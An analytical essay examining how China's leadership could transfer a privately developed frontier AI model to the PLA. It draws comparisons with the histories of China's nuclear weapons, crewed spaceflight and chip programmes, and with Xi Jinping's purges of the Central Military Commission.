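Two further laws apply in peacetime. The first, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, including that of the PLA's intelligence bodies. The Cyberspace Force bureau whose people reportedly visited Zhipu would presumably qualify. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but it doesn't mention software. The request must also be for intelligence purposes, so a cyber-espionage unit would have a better claim to a model than a logistics office.

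Under the state secrets law, revised in 2024, officials can restrict a model while leaving it with the company. If they classified the weights, the company could no longer publish them or send them abroad, and employees who worked closely with them would need permission to travel. The CMC sets the scope of military secrets, and a civilian secrecy agency, working with other central bodies, sets the scope of other state secrets. Whether officials classified the weights as a military secret would be an early sign of whether the military or civilian authorities were claiming the model.

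### Party committees and state shares

Under its charter, the Party forms an organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, so every large AI company probably has one. The Party committee helps to decide major questions in a state-owned company, but its formal role in a private company is weaker, mainly carrying out Party policy and making sure that the firm obeys the law.

State investors can also buy influence with small stakes. In 2021 an investor backed by the CAC bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained a board seat. State-appointed directors and Party secretaries can tell their superiors what a company is building, perhaps long before any announcement, and can pass instructions to managers. These superiors are generally civilian officials or local Party leaders, so the CMC would normally get this information secondhand.

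### A transfer within a month

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a 2-trillion-parameter model and told only a few officials about it. It keeps the weights on rented machines in another province. Xi wants the PLA to have the weights within a month.

| Step | Who orders or signs | Who must cooperate | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the military recipient | Xi, as CMC chairman | CMC departments and the forces that want the model | Rival claims and vacant senior posts |
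| Instruct the civilian side | The Party leadership, probably with the State Council | The NDRC, MIIT and Zhejiang's leaders | Officials who want the model for the economy |
| Freeze the model | Secrecy officials, with the CMC if it is a military secret | The company's staff | Copies that have already left the building |
| Agree the terms | The company's chief executive and a PLA procurement office | Directors and large shareholders | Price, exclusivity and what to tell investors |
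| Copy the weights | The company | The cloud operator and the staff with the encryption keys | Missing keys, or the wrong version |
| Run the model | The PLA unit | The company's engineers | Unsuitable chips, missing code and security vetting |

Xi would probably avoid mobilisation, because an order from the president would alarm investors and foreign governments before the PLA had a working system. Even the faster emergency procedure requires a direct threat and a report to the legislature. A contract backed by an instruction from the Party leadership would be quicker and would attract less attention. The Party's Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC can also issue a joint document, as they did in 2016 with their guidelines on integrating economic and defence development. Local officials would then not have to choose between two chains of command.

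Copying the weights is easy. At one byte per parameter, they fill 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under half an hour.

If the company encrypted the weights, the PLA would still need the keys even if the cloud operator handed over every disk. But the operator could lock the company out of its machines, which would stop managers from deleting or moving the model during the negotiations. Local authorities could also monitor the company closely, as Zhejiang's reportedly have done with DeepSeek.

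Managers would be unlikely to refuse outright. They would do better to delay or to hand over an earlier version that lacks the latest training. The PLA might not notice, and to check the model it would probably have to borrow testers from a laboratory or a rival developer. Bringing in a rival would create a new secrecy problem.

To run the model, the unit would also need the code that loads the weights, the correct settings and the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces that a model processes. If the company built its software for Nvidia chips and the unit had Huawei's, engineers might need weeks to adapt it. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips just to hold its weights, and the unit would need many times that number to serve a large organisation. The engineers who can do this work may have no clearance for a military network.

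The PLA could therefore probably obtain a copy within a month, and might be able to run the model for a small group in that time. Exclusive control would take much longer, because the company would still have backups, intermediate versions saved during training, and people who know how to make the model again. Removing all of this would destroy one of China's most valuable companies, and the NDRC and the provincial government would have reasons to argue against it. It would be simpler to leave the company running under guard, with the PLA as a privileged customer.

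### Does the pipeline work?

Hoffman and the House committees that investigated Chinese AI regard the transfer of civilian technology to the PLA as an established system, and they have considerable evidence. Private companies make up most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers, units ask for DeepSeek and Qwen by name, and the new mobilisation law requires preparation in peacetime. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes an official definition of mobilisation that includes converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities".

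Most of the purchases involve ordinary products or models that anyone can download, so little can be learned from them about military access to a company's best unreleased model. No public record describes a Chinese company handing such a model to the armed forces, and the closest known case is the reported visits to Zhipu.

Secrecy rules, the first obstacle sceptics raise, would hardly delay the transfer of a single model. A company needs an approved secrecy qualification before it can do classified weapons work, and a small firm may lack the time and money to get one. This explains much about the ordinary market, but a company can deliver a model file without learning what the PLA does with it, and the leadership can waive the qualification.

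A better objection is that companies and local officials have had weak incentives to help the military. The PLA's average AI contract with a private supplier is trivial to a company like Alibaba. A company that sells to the PLA can also lose its foreign business. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist for allegedly helping China's military to modernise. China Brief notes that local officials neglected defence projects because promotion depended on economic growth, and that many local mobilisation offices had few staff or only part-time ones.

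These incentives suggest that frontier developers won't volunteer their best work, and that a programme relying on thousands of willing firms will achieve less than its planners expect. The incentives matter much less if Xi personally wants one model from one company. The company would then have to weigh lost sales against angering leaders who can detain its executives, and the local officials would have a strong reason to help.

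The sceptics' weakest evidence is that the phrase "military-civil fusion" has disappeared from official documents. Cheung's account fits a government that hid an unpopular label and continued the policy. The successor phrase appears in a law and a five-year plan, so Beijing is very unlikely to have abandoned the policy, though neither document proves that integration is going well. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out that Beijing often uses national laws to formalise what local governments already do. Some of the new provisions may therefore describe existing practices.

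中国军网's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), an interview with two legal and military scholars on the PLA's news website, dates the Party's decision to reform mobilisation to 2019. The new law arrived seven years later, which is slow for a system meant to move quickly from peace to war. But the Party did not wait for it. In October 2021 the legislature's standing committee temporarily adjusted parts of the old law so that the reform could go ahead, and called for the statute to be amended once the new arrangements had matured. Beijing could also make temporary adjustments for an AI model that fits no existing category, and amend the law later.

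## Who held China's earlier strategic technologies?

A civilian ministry built China's first nuclear weapons, and the Central Military Commission took direct command of the missile force about three years after the first nuclear test. The PLA's equipment system runs crewed spaceflight, although the programme's aims are mostly civilian. Vice-premiers, state funds and companies have led the effort to make advanced chips, which the armed forces also need. These cases differ in who developed, funded and controlled the technology.

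### How a ministry built the bomb

China officially started its nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). In 1957 the Soviet Union promised a prototype bomb and technical data, but in June 1959 refused to deliver them. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left by August 1960. *Between Aid and Restriction*, by the historians Shen and Xia, concludes that the break came far too late to stop China, because Soviet help had already given it a nuclear industry.

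The Second Ministry of Machine Building, the government ministry in charge of the nuclear industry, had to finish the work alone. It had set up a weapons design office, the Ninth Bureau, in January 1958. According to Wikipedia's *Second Ministry of Machine Building*, the National Defence Science and Technology Commission began overseeing the ministry the same year. The commission was a PLA body under Marshal Nie Rongzhen, so the military supervised the civilians who did the building.

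*Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation from China's official history of the nuclear industry, describes the ministry as making the main technical choices. The ministry had started on two routes to a bomb, one using enriched uranium and the other plutonium. After the Soviet withdrawal it concentrated on the nearly complete uranium plant in Lanzhou and paused the plutonium line. The plant first produced highly enriched uranium of the required quality on 14 January 1964. The weapons institute in Beijing had no test site, so it borrowed a firing range from army engineers.

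The state supported this work partly by taking resources from other projects. Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, put other projects second to nuclear weapons. In 1961, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* ordered the transfer of 178 specialists, managers and officials to the ministry, most or all of them by October. The Health Ministry had to provide about 50 medical staff and set aside a Beijing hospital, and the Coal Ministry had to give up an experienced mining team. The ministry's supplies travelled as military freight to keep them secret and on time.

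The Central Committee could do this because its list contained only Party-state organisations and no private companies. *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) groups the contributors into industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defence research institutes and local bodies.

Jiang, who works at a nuclear industry plant, presents the programme as a demonstration of socialism's advantages. Such accounts need some caution, since *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025) describes sustained interest among top leaders in commemorating the nuclear past. *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025) gives a more institutional account, in which both the Academy's plans for scientific fields and the leadership's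 defence tasks shaped the programme.

### The Central Special Committee

In 1962 the Party created the Central Special Committee, chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, to oversee nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. Huang (2023), in *Whole Nation System and Top-level Decision*, traces the committee's origins to 1955. The committee could settle claims on people and materials that neither the Second Ministry nor Nie's commission could settle alone.

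The 15-member committee's records show civilians and soldiers working on the same decisions. On 21 September 1964, Zhou Enlai told Mao that the committee had met twice that month, and asked him to decide when to hold the first nuclear test (Zhou 1964, *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*). China could test that autumn, wait until April or May 1965, or delay further and link the test to new bases and the production of missiles and warheads. Luo Ruiqing, the PLA's chief of staff, had sent Mao a report. Zhou added that if Luo was travelling, General Zhang Aiping could brief Mao with Liu Xiyao and Liu Jie, who both helped run the Second Ministry.

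According to a book extract by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, published in ThePrint as *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, Mao chose the early date, saying "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." Zhang ran preparations at the test site and reported to Zhou over a dedicated telephone line. Zhou instructed that only eight people should know the timing, including the Politburo Standing Committee and the CMC's two vice-chairmen. The committee could coordinate the whole programme and recommend a course, but Mao made the final decision.

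The committee also approved technical plans, including the reactor design for China's first nuclear submarine and the site for a test version on land, both in August 1965. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party, then disrupted construction so badly that after two years the builders had finished only the earthworks of the main plant. The CMC sent a special letter in August 1967 urging everyone involved to cooperate, and in July 1968 Mao ordered troops to help. The builders finished the land-based reactor in April 1970.

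The military therefore became more involved when civilian administration was failing, even though the submarine was years from service. The turmoil also affected military officials. Nie had to resign from the defence science commission in 1969, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nie Rongzhen*. The Central Special Committee was still meeting in 1979.

### How the armed forces got the warheads

China formed a missile force, the Second Artillery, in 1966. In 1967 the CMC took direct control of the force's development, deployment and operations (Cunningham 2019, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*). Other services received the CMC's orders through regional commands.

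The timing probably reflects the weapon's progress from an experiment to something a unit could fire. The device in the 1964 test stood on a tower and could not be launched on a missile. Soon afterwards the leadership planned an air-drop test for 1965, a missile test with a nuclear warhead for 1966 and a hydrogen bomb test for 1967. A missile that could carry a warhead needed trained crews and a chain of command. The 1967 date applies to command but may not apply to custody, because it is less clear when the ministry first handed over finished warheads.

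Chinese strategists and missile officers generally say the new force could not launch without help from other PLA units until 1984, 17 years after the CMC's regulations.

In peacetime the PLA stores the warheads for its land-based missiles separately, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi Province. According to Cunningham, the depot may send them to missile units only when the CMC and the Politburo raise the alert level. Mark Stokes, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), describes storage as a separate system that the missile force manages.

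Specialists call preventing unauthorised use negative control, and ensuring that an ordered launch happens positive control. China's leaders have favoured negative control. They kept warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, even after China probably acquired technical locks that should have made this separation unnecessary. Storing them this way makes the force easier for an enemy to destroy in a surprise attack.

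Xi's purges have given the leadership another reason for caution. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), considers it unlikely, after the removal of missile force leaders, that warheads would be given to the military under normal circumstances. A military force already manages the depot, so "the military" here presumably means the brigades that would launch the missiles.

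Newer weapons make central storage harder. Some US officials have told the same analysts that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, although nobody has confirmed this. A submarine at sea cannot collect warheads from mountain storage in Shaanxi once a crisis begins. If China wants its submarines and missile silos ready to fire quickly, it will have to let the crews keep the warheads.

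Party leaders set the policy for using nuclear weapons before the armed forces had any. Five days before the 1964 test, Zhou began drafting the promise never to use them first, with help from a deputy foreign minister and the editor of the People's Daily. A 1996 textbook for the missile force still treated that promise as binding, and allowed a counterattack only after an enemy nuclear attack and only on the CMC's order. According to Cunningham, the top leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise use.

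### Crewed spaceflight

The China Manned Space Agency, which runs the country's crewed flights, comes under the PLA's equipment department. But The Strategist's *Many Chinese military arrests touch on crewed spaceflight agency* notes that human spaceflight has little military value in itself, although some of its technologies could have military uses. China's main plans for crewed spaceflight are civilian. SpacePolicyOnline (2026) reports that China intends to expand its Tiangong space station to six modules, operate it for at least 15 years and send astronauts to the Moon as early as 2030.

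The military largely inherited its role in crewed spaceflight. When Party leaders approved the programme in 1992, a defence science body descended from Nie's commission ran the launch sites and answered to both the State Council and the CMC. A 1998 reorganisation split that body, and crewed spaceflight went with the military half to the PLA's new General Armaments Department, the predecessor of today's Equipment Development Department. No discovery or crisis prompted the transfer, and the programme's purpose stayed the same.

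State-owned aerospace companies build the spacecraft and rockets. The heads of some state enterprises have sat on the agency's governing committee, so the builders have had a say in a programme that the military manages. General Li Shangfu led the agency for five years. The Strategist found that many of the military and defence industry figures arrested recently had links to the agency, so a purge of the PLA can affect even a programme with few military uses.

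If use determined who controlled a technology, a civilian agency would run China's crewed spaceflight programme, which mainly serves research and national prestige. China has such an agency, the China National Space Administration, but the programme went to the military, which already had the launch sites and managers when it began.

### Advanced chips

Civilians have led China's effort to catch up in chipmaking, even though chips have military uses such as guiding missiles and running radars. In 2018 Liu He, a vice-premier and Xi's top economic adviser, took charge of a task force on technology reform. *New big role for trade war negotiator Liu He on tech panel* (Leng) reported that he was also appointed deputy head of the State Council's main science group. By 2021, according to a source quoted by the Taipei Times (2021), he was also overseeing projects to develop Chinese chip-design software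 and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

A meeting of Liu's task force that May discussed new kinds of chips. The South China Morning Post compared the "whole-country approach" to the mobilisation for the atomic bomb. One similarity is that a foreign power was denying China technology in both cases. A vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which absorbed the State Council's science group in 2023, but outsiders learned this only when the South China Morning Post reported it in June 2024.

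The Central Committee had far more control over the bomb's builders than Liu had over chipmakers. Chipmakers own their factories, recruit their engineers and sell most of their products to civilian customers. State investors hold large stakes in some of these companies, and the national chip funds pay for new plants. The armed forces can buy chips or order special ones, but nobody has to authorise the use of each chip as leaders authorise a nuclear launch.

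Progress has also been slower. In 2018 a newspaper close to MOST listed 35 technologies, including chips and lithography machines, for which China depended on foreigners. Cheung cites a 2023 review by Chinese media that reduced the list to 14, but also an assessment from the same year that predicted China's chip industry would still trail the world's leaders in 2030. A small stock of warheads was enough for deterrence, whatever each one cost, but a chip factory has to make millions of nearly perfect chips at a price customers will pay, using equipment from many suppliers.

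The table compares the three technologies, adding who built them and when a hand-over took place to the five powers.

| | Nuclear weapons | Crewed spaceflight | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A civilian ministry, with help from institutes and other ministries | State-owned aerospace companies | State-owned and private companies |
| Making rules | Party leaders set the policy, and the CMC regulates the missile force | The military equipment system, within plans that Party leaders approve | Civilian ministries |
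| Paying | The state | The state | State funds, banks and companies |
| Custody | The PLA, mainly in a central depot | The space agency and PLA launch sites | Companies, then their customers |
| Authority to use | Top leaders on the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee | The agency, with major missions needing approval from above | Each buyer |
| Appointing and removing | The CMC appoints the missile force's officers | The CMC appoints the agency's military leaders | Company boards, under Party and shareholder influence |
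| Hand-over to the military | Command in 1967, as missiles became usable | 1998, through a reorganisation | None |

### How far an AI model resembles a warhead

A warhead has one purpose, and a government can benefit from owning it without ever firing it, so China can keep most of its warheads locked in a mountain. A frontier model, by contrast, is useful only when its owner runs it, and companies, hospitals, spies and weapons designers could all want to use it at the same time.

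Custody also matters less for an AI model, because people can copy its weights in minutes. The Second Ministry needed years to build the plant that produced its first batch of bomb-grade uranium, and every further warhead needed more material. The ministry no longer had a warhead after delivering it, but a company that gave the PLA a model's weights would still have them.

AI models also become outdated much faster than warheads, which can serve for decades with maintenance. The CMC directly controlled the missile force but not the ministry's weapons designers, and this separation did little harm because the weapons changed slowly. With AI, the same separation would leave the armed forces with a copy that soon became outdated, so control over researchers and computers could matter more than control over any one model's weights.

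Officials can move people, for example under the mobilisation law's rules on specialists, but repeating the transfers of 1961 would be difficult. The staff who moved to the Second Ministry already worked for the state and had few other choices. AI researchers work for companies that pay for much of the computing with revenue and private capital. If the state moved the best researchers into a ministry or a military institute, it might lose that money and many of the researchers.

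Leaders in the 1960s could also tell when a nuclear test had succeeded, because the explosion was obvious and Zhou had a direct line to the test site. An AI company's most important advance might first appear as test results on an employee's screen. Officials would need someone who understood the results and was willing to report them.

The Central Special Committee is still a useful precedent. It brought soldiers and civilian officials together under a leader who could call on the whole Party-state, without giving either group ownership of the programme. Cheung thinks the Central Science and Technology Commission brings China almost back to this kind of leadership, although it manages a larger, more international and more commercial system. A similar committee could divide access to a frontier model between the PLA and civilian users. But a private company would be harder to work with than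 the Coal Ministry was, and the committee might have only days to make decisions that Zhou's committee could discuss for weeks.

How a technology is used only partly explains who holds it. The explanation fits nuclear weapons, because custody moved towards military units as the weapons became usable. It also fits chips, which stay with companies because they have thousands of uses, but it does not fit crewed spaceflight. If it held for a general-purpose AI model, there would be several holders at once, with the PLA keeping a copy for secret work and the company keeping another for its customers.

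China's military communications developed in a similar way. In 1994, according to Cunningham, top military leaders recognised that the PLA needed a modern network but proposed that the civilian government build it, for civilian use in peacetime and military use in wartime. The missile force also reportedly has a dedicated fibre-optic network, and its brigades keep their command network separate from the ordinary internet. Frontier AI is more like these networks than like a warhead, because civilians and the military need the same technology and the military also needs its own protected version.

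The earlier cases also suggest that the kind of foreign threat matters. The Soviet refusal in 1959 and American restrictions on chips led to large efforts under civilian leaders. By contrast, Cheung describes how the leadership responded to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 with the 995 programme, in which the PLA and the weapons industry developed anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth aircraft. A foreign lead in AI might bring more money to civilian developers, while an attack using AI might bring in the military, but a few cases are weak evidence for a rule.

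A different choice of technologies could have changed the result. The armed forces manage BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which also serves civilian phones and cars. If BeiDou replaced chips in the table, the military would hold all three technologies, while including nuclear power or high-speed rail would shift the balance towards civilians. People also remember successful programmes better than abandoned ones, and secret failures may never enter the record. The share of cases in which the military ended up in charge therefore cannot be used as the probability that it would take charge of a frontier model.

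## If Xi heads both sides, does it matter which body holds the system?

The Party commands every organ of the Party-state, and Xi Jinping leads the Party. He chairs the CMC himself, and two of his deputies run the commissions above the CAC and MOST. If a company's model went to the army, it would pass from one set of his subordinates to another, so it might make little difference whether a civilian body or the CMC holds it.

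This objection is strong because Xi can appoint and remove the people in charge on both sides, and over time that power overrides the others. He could probably get a copy of a company's model to the PLA within a month. Chinese commentators make a similar argument about the Party rather than Xi. In The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who now runs a think tank, rejects the foreign view that Xi's "personal power" has become concentrated. He says the army's basic principle has always been the Party's absolute leadership. If so, ministers and generals both answer to the Party, whoever leads it.

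Xi's leadership of both sides establishes who may give the final order about an AI system. It explains less about the people who would have to carry out that order, or about what happens when someone else has his job.

### Depending on people who know more

Economists call the difficulty of getting others to act on your behalf the principal-agent problem. Suppose a woman takes her car to a garage because the brakes feel soft. She chooses the garage and can refuse to pay. But the mechanic knows more about brakes and she doesn't see him work, so she can't tell whether he replaced the right part or whether it needed replacing. She could ask for a second opinion or threaten to sue. The threat may make him more careful, but it also gives him a stronger reason to hide a mistake.

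Xi cannot train, test or operate a frontier model, so he would depend on people who can. His experience with the PLA, which Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University describes in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (2026), suggests how hard it might be to control them. Early in his rule, at a conference in Gutian, Xi told the PLA's leaders to return to their austere roots. He also brought down two former vice-chairmen of the CMC, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong. Corruption still spread through several parts of the PLA, and some of those responsible were officers Xi had promoted. Wuthnow concludes that there is a limit to any Party leader's control of the army.

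One reason is that the PLA investigates itself. Wuthnow points out that neither civilian auditors nor the Ministry of State Security can conduct a wider investigation. Xi tried to get information from more than one source inside the military through his 2015 and 2016 reforms, which gave him a department for political work and personnel, a military legal system and a Discipline Inspection Commission. The purges have since removed leaders of the first two, and Wuthnow sees signs of turmoil in the CMC's General Office, which controls access to Xi. That leaves the Discipline Inspection Commission, which is itself part of the military and whose head, Zhang Shengmin, is the only CMC member besides Xi.

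Fear makes the information that reaches Xi less reliable. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, raises this problem in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If Xi purged top generals partly because they doubted that the PLA could meet his goals for 2027, their successors will have learned to report only good news. An Asia Society analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, expects new commanders to tell Xi that invasion plans are ready even when they know otherwise.

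A general in charge of an AI programme would have the same incentive to exaggerate, and Xi would find it harder to catch him than to catch a company. Customers, competitors and foreign governments test published Chinese models, as the American testing centre did with GLM-5.3, and Xi's officials can read the results. Nobody outside the PLA would test a secret military model. Companies' unpublished models are easier to check than military ones by a smaller margin, because managers can exaggerate too and the civilian agencies have little technical skill of their own.

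### The same superior, a different use

Two organisations with the same superior could also do very different things with the same system. The differences in the table are tendencies, though. A company working for the state under guard would come to look more like the military column.

| | A company under civilian regulators | An organisation under the CMC |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Staff, investors, cloud operators and customers each know part of what is happening | Closed networks and vetted staff, with no need to publish |
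| Speed | Quick to improve a model, slow to agree on a use that several agencies care about | A single chain of command, but major decisions wait for Xi |
| Aims | Revenue, economic growth and wider use of Chinese models | Combat, intelligence and loyalty to the Party |
| Outside scrutiny | Users, shareholders, rivals, regulators and foreign testers | The PLA's own discipline inspectors |

Most decisions about a system would never reach Xi. Engineers would choose which tasks to improve first, and managers would ration computing time among users. These choices would probably favour paying customers in a company and breaking into foreign networks in the Cyberspace Force. Xi could overrule them, but only if he knew about them and had time to consider them. Saunders and colleagues already doubted in 2019 that he had time for all the military decisions sent to him.

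Foreign governments would react differently as well, and American officials could hardly treat a model as a commercial product if the CMC held it.

### Rulers who fear their own guards

A ruler who expects a coup has a further reason to care who holds a powerful weapon. Such rulers take steps to make their armed forces unable to overthrow them, which political scientists call "coup-proofing". One common step is to divide force between organisations that balance each other. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept a Republican Guard separate from Iraq's regular army. But rival forces cooperate badly and duplicate each other's equipment.

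China's leaders have had reason to worry that the army might not promptly obey the chairman of the CMC. Deng Xiaoping held that post in June 1989, when the PLA was ordered to use lethal force in Beijing. John Culver, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, writes in the CSIS collection that the order came after weeks of resistance inside the PLA. Some serving commanders and several generals from the revolutionary era initially opposed military intervention.

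Afterwards, the half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing tried to remove or sideline key generals who had opposed the crackdown. By mid-1992, six of the seven regional commanders had gone, and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. The struggle ended only when both Yangs lost their military posts that year. Culver thinks Xi wants to be sure the army would obey in another such crisis.

Xi has also tended to break up large military organisations, including the four general departments and the Strategic Support Force. Both changes had ordinary managerial explanations, so they are weak evidence that he fears a coup, but they do suggest that he dislikes large concentrations of power below him.

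A strategically decisive AI system would concentrate power in the hands of any general who controlled it. A ruler worried about a coup might leave the weights with a company and give the PLA only access, or require two bodies to act together before anyone could use the system. China's leaders have done something similar by storing most nuclear warheads away from the brigades that would launch them. Xi could also give identical copies of a model to two rival bodies so that neither had a monopoly, but each extra copy would make the model easier to steal.

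Xi's command of both sides will also end. Brian Hart of CSIS considers it a safe bet that Xi will keep his post at the 2027 Party congress, which would leave him in charge until at least 2032. Hart thinks Xi learned how much the army matters to a leader's long-term position from the experience of Hu Jintao, whose predecessor kept the CMC chairmanship for two years after Hu became Party leader. If Xi died suddenly, the Party and the army might have different leaders for a while, or there might be no agreed leader at all. It would then matter more which body held a decisive system than at any time during his rule.

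### Do Chinese agencies bargain or obey?

The objection assumes that orders from the top determine what Chinese agencies do. Many scholars have disagreed. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and David Lampton set out the main alternative, "fragmented authoritarianism", in a 1992 book on Chinese policymaking. In this view the Party allows no rival for power, but authority below the top leaders is split among ministries, provinces and cities, which bargain over policy. Officials can delay policies they dislike or adapt them to suit themselves.

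Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that AI policy has moved away from this pattern and towards "securitisation", or treating a subject as a matter of national security, which justifies stronger central control. His main example is chips. The government aimed for China to make 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the figure at about 30 per cent. Local governments had put the economic potential of AI ahead of the centre's concerns about security and defence.

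Bartley argues that Beijing has coordinated AI development more tightly since about 2022 because the bottom-up approach was not meeting its objectives. American export controls were another reason, since local subsidies alone could not replace the foreign technology China had lost. In July 2025 Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

Bartley does not claim the change is complete. He describes a hybrid in which local governments and firms still have room to act where growth and markets matter most, while the Party imposes control on technologies it considers vital. He also rejects the idea that China acts as a single rational planner.

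The article is short, and much of its evidence comes from policy documents that promise better coordination, which governments often do because they lack it. Xi's 2025 complaint about local officials can also count against the argument, because it came about three years after the centre had begun to tighten control.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) gives more weight to competition. Yu calls the system "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan that the government builds the stage while enterprises put on the show. The state plans the electricity, data centres, chips and education that AI depends on, then invites firms to compete. Provinces and cities compete as well, for talent and for investment in favoured industries.

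Recent events fit the hybrid fairly well. Companies won changes to the draft export list, and several agencies fought over control of the AI safety association. Beijing also forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, although both companies were headquartered abroad. Officials seem to bargain over most AI policy but act firmly when they think a foreign rival is about to acquire something important.

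If bargaining continued over a decisive system, the body that held it would be well placed to shape its use. Securitisation would leave that body less freedom, but it would not determine which body held the system. Party leaders could treat an AI model as a security matter and still leave it with a company under guard, or give it to the civilian Ministry of State Security. Bartley's argument is about how tightly the Party would control the system, and it is compatible with either a civilian body or the Central Military Commission holding it.

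### From seven members to two

The purges of the PLA are the best available test of whether formal command brings trust. When the Party appointed Xi and six others to a new CMC in 2022, he had already led the armed forces for ten years, so he had had plenty of time to choose people he could rely on.

| Member in 2022 | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
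| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, then expelled |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, and later defence minister | Expelled from the Party in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Head of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, then expelled |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Expelled in October 2025 |
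| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025, in the Politburo since October 2026 |

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. He was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and Xi had kept him on past the normal retirement age. He was also one of the very few serving officers who had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. In *Unusual speed and potential triggers*, Daria Impiombato and Helena Legarda of the Berlin think tank MERICS found the speed and timing of the case more unusual than the choice of target, since Xi's campaigns have removed senior people for years.

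The official charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli changed over the year. In January, the PLA's newspaper said they had "severely trampled on" the chairman responsibility system, which gives Xi the final say inside the CMC. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) noted that, unlike in earlier cases, officials had not accused the two men of taking bribes. By September, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) had reported that they formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal and accepted huge bribes in return for promotions.

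Christensen calls the corruption charge a red herring, because anyone near the top of the PLA has given, taken or at least tolerated bribes. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took Zhang's slow progress on the goals for 2027 as a sign of disloyalty.

Wuthnow tested explanations for the purges against the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and the end of 2025. If Xi had been destroying one faction, most of the officers should have had a common patron. Eighteen had some career connection to He Weidong, but most of the 43 had no connection to either him or Miao Hua, and only a handful had notable ties to Zhang Youxia. The early cases clustered in the Rocket Force and the equipment system, and later ones spread across the services. Wuthnow thinks a drive for combat readiness best explains most of the purges, though he finds fear of a rival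 more plausible in Zhang Youxia's case. He accepts that career records cannot reveal secret friendships.

The purges went far below the CMC. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of more than 100 senior officers purged or possibly purged since 2022. M. Taylor Fravel, a contributor to the same CSIS collection, calculated that the cases affected about 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 top positions. Only 36 of the removals were official by early 2026. The researchers inferred the rest from officers' disappearance from public life, so the true number could be lower.

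Xi apparently met no open resistance when he removed these men, which supports the objection. Even a general who had been his closest military ally could not keep his post against Xi's wishes. Xi could presumably remove the people in charge of an AI system just as easily.

But he had chosen all six of the generals on the CMC, and after four years he had kept only one. In March he told delegates to the legislature that nobody in the military should harbour disloyalty to the Party, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). He would hardly have needed to say so if being chairman guaranteed loyalty. The removals were also slow, with two and a half years between the first dismissals in the Rocket Force and the investigation of Zhang Youxia. An army can recover from a delay like that, but if Xi learned after two years that the people running a decisive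 AI system had been misleading him, removing them might come too late.

### Why the seats are still empty

The Party's Central Committee chooses the CMC's members, so Xi could have filled the vacancies at any of its full meetings. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, made this point in August in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim suggested that Xi might accept damage to the army's readiness in exchange for political reliability, or might regard the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that he and his personal staff handle the important decisions.

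Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the Central Committee met again in late October and confirmed 33 expulsions. The CMC still has five empty seats, but IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) cites a report in The Diplomat that the meeting was not called to make appointments, so the lack of new members is only modest evidence for Lim's view.

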